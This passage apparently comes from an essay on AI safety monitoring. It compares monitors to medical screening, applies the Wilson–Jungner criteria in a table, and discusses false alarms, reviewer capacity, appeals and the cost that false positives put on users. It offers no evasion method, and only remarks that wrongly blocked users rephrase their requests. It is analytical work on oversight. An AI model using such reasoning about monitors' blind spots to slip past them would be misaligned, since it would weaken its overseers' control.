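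As in medical screening, acting on a flag is justified only if the posterior odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a catch. But an operator can't ask the flagged person to choose that ratio for everyone. Monitoring for signs of distress is an exception, because it is meant to help the flagged user. OpenAI compares this monitoring with testing for rare diseases and says that catching a useful share of cases means tolerating some false positives. Those false positives are easier to accept if a flag leads to a more careful reply or a crisis line number than if it leads to a closed account.

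In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten criteria, written by J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner, for deciding whether to screen for a disease. The table applies a shortened version to monitors.

| Wilson–Jungner criterion | Could an operator of monitors meet it? |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important problem | Yes, for weapons or major theft; less clearly for minor breaches of instructions |
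| An accepted treatment exists | Partly; an operator can block an action, but correcting a model's behaviour is harder |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Only with enough reviewers for the number of alerts |
| The condition has a recognisable early stage | Sometimes; preparatory steps often look harmless |
| A suitable test exists | Only if its error rates are acceptable at the real prevalence |
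| The test is acceptable to the population | Uncertain; users may not know about it or be able to refuse |
| Doctors understand how the condition develops | Rarely; little is known about how often small violations lead to serious ones |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Yes, although reviewers may apply it differently |
| The cost is reasonable in relation to overall spending | Possibly, but the operator doesn't bear the whole cost of false alarms |
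| Screening is a continuing process | Yes, more easily than in medicine |

An operator can meet several of these criteria by hiring reviewers, writing a clear policy and repeating its measurements. The hardest criteria to meet involve knowledge that medicine built up over decades, such as which early signs lead to serious harm and what to do about them.

The ninth criterion is a particular problem because an operator could save money by leaving users to deal with false alarms. Letting users appeal would reduce the harm to them and give the operator examples of harmless items that the monitor had flagged. Those examples would not be a random sample, though, because many people whose requests are wrongly blocked will rephrase them or give up.
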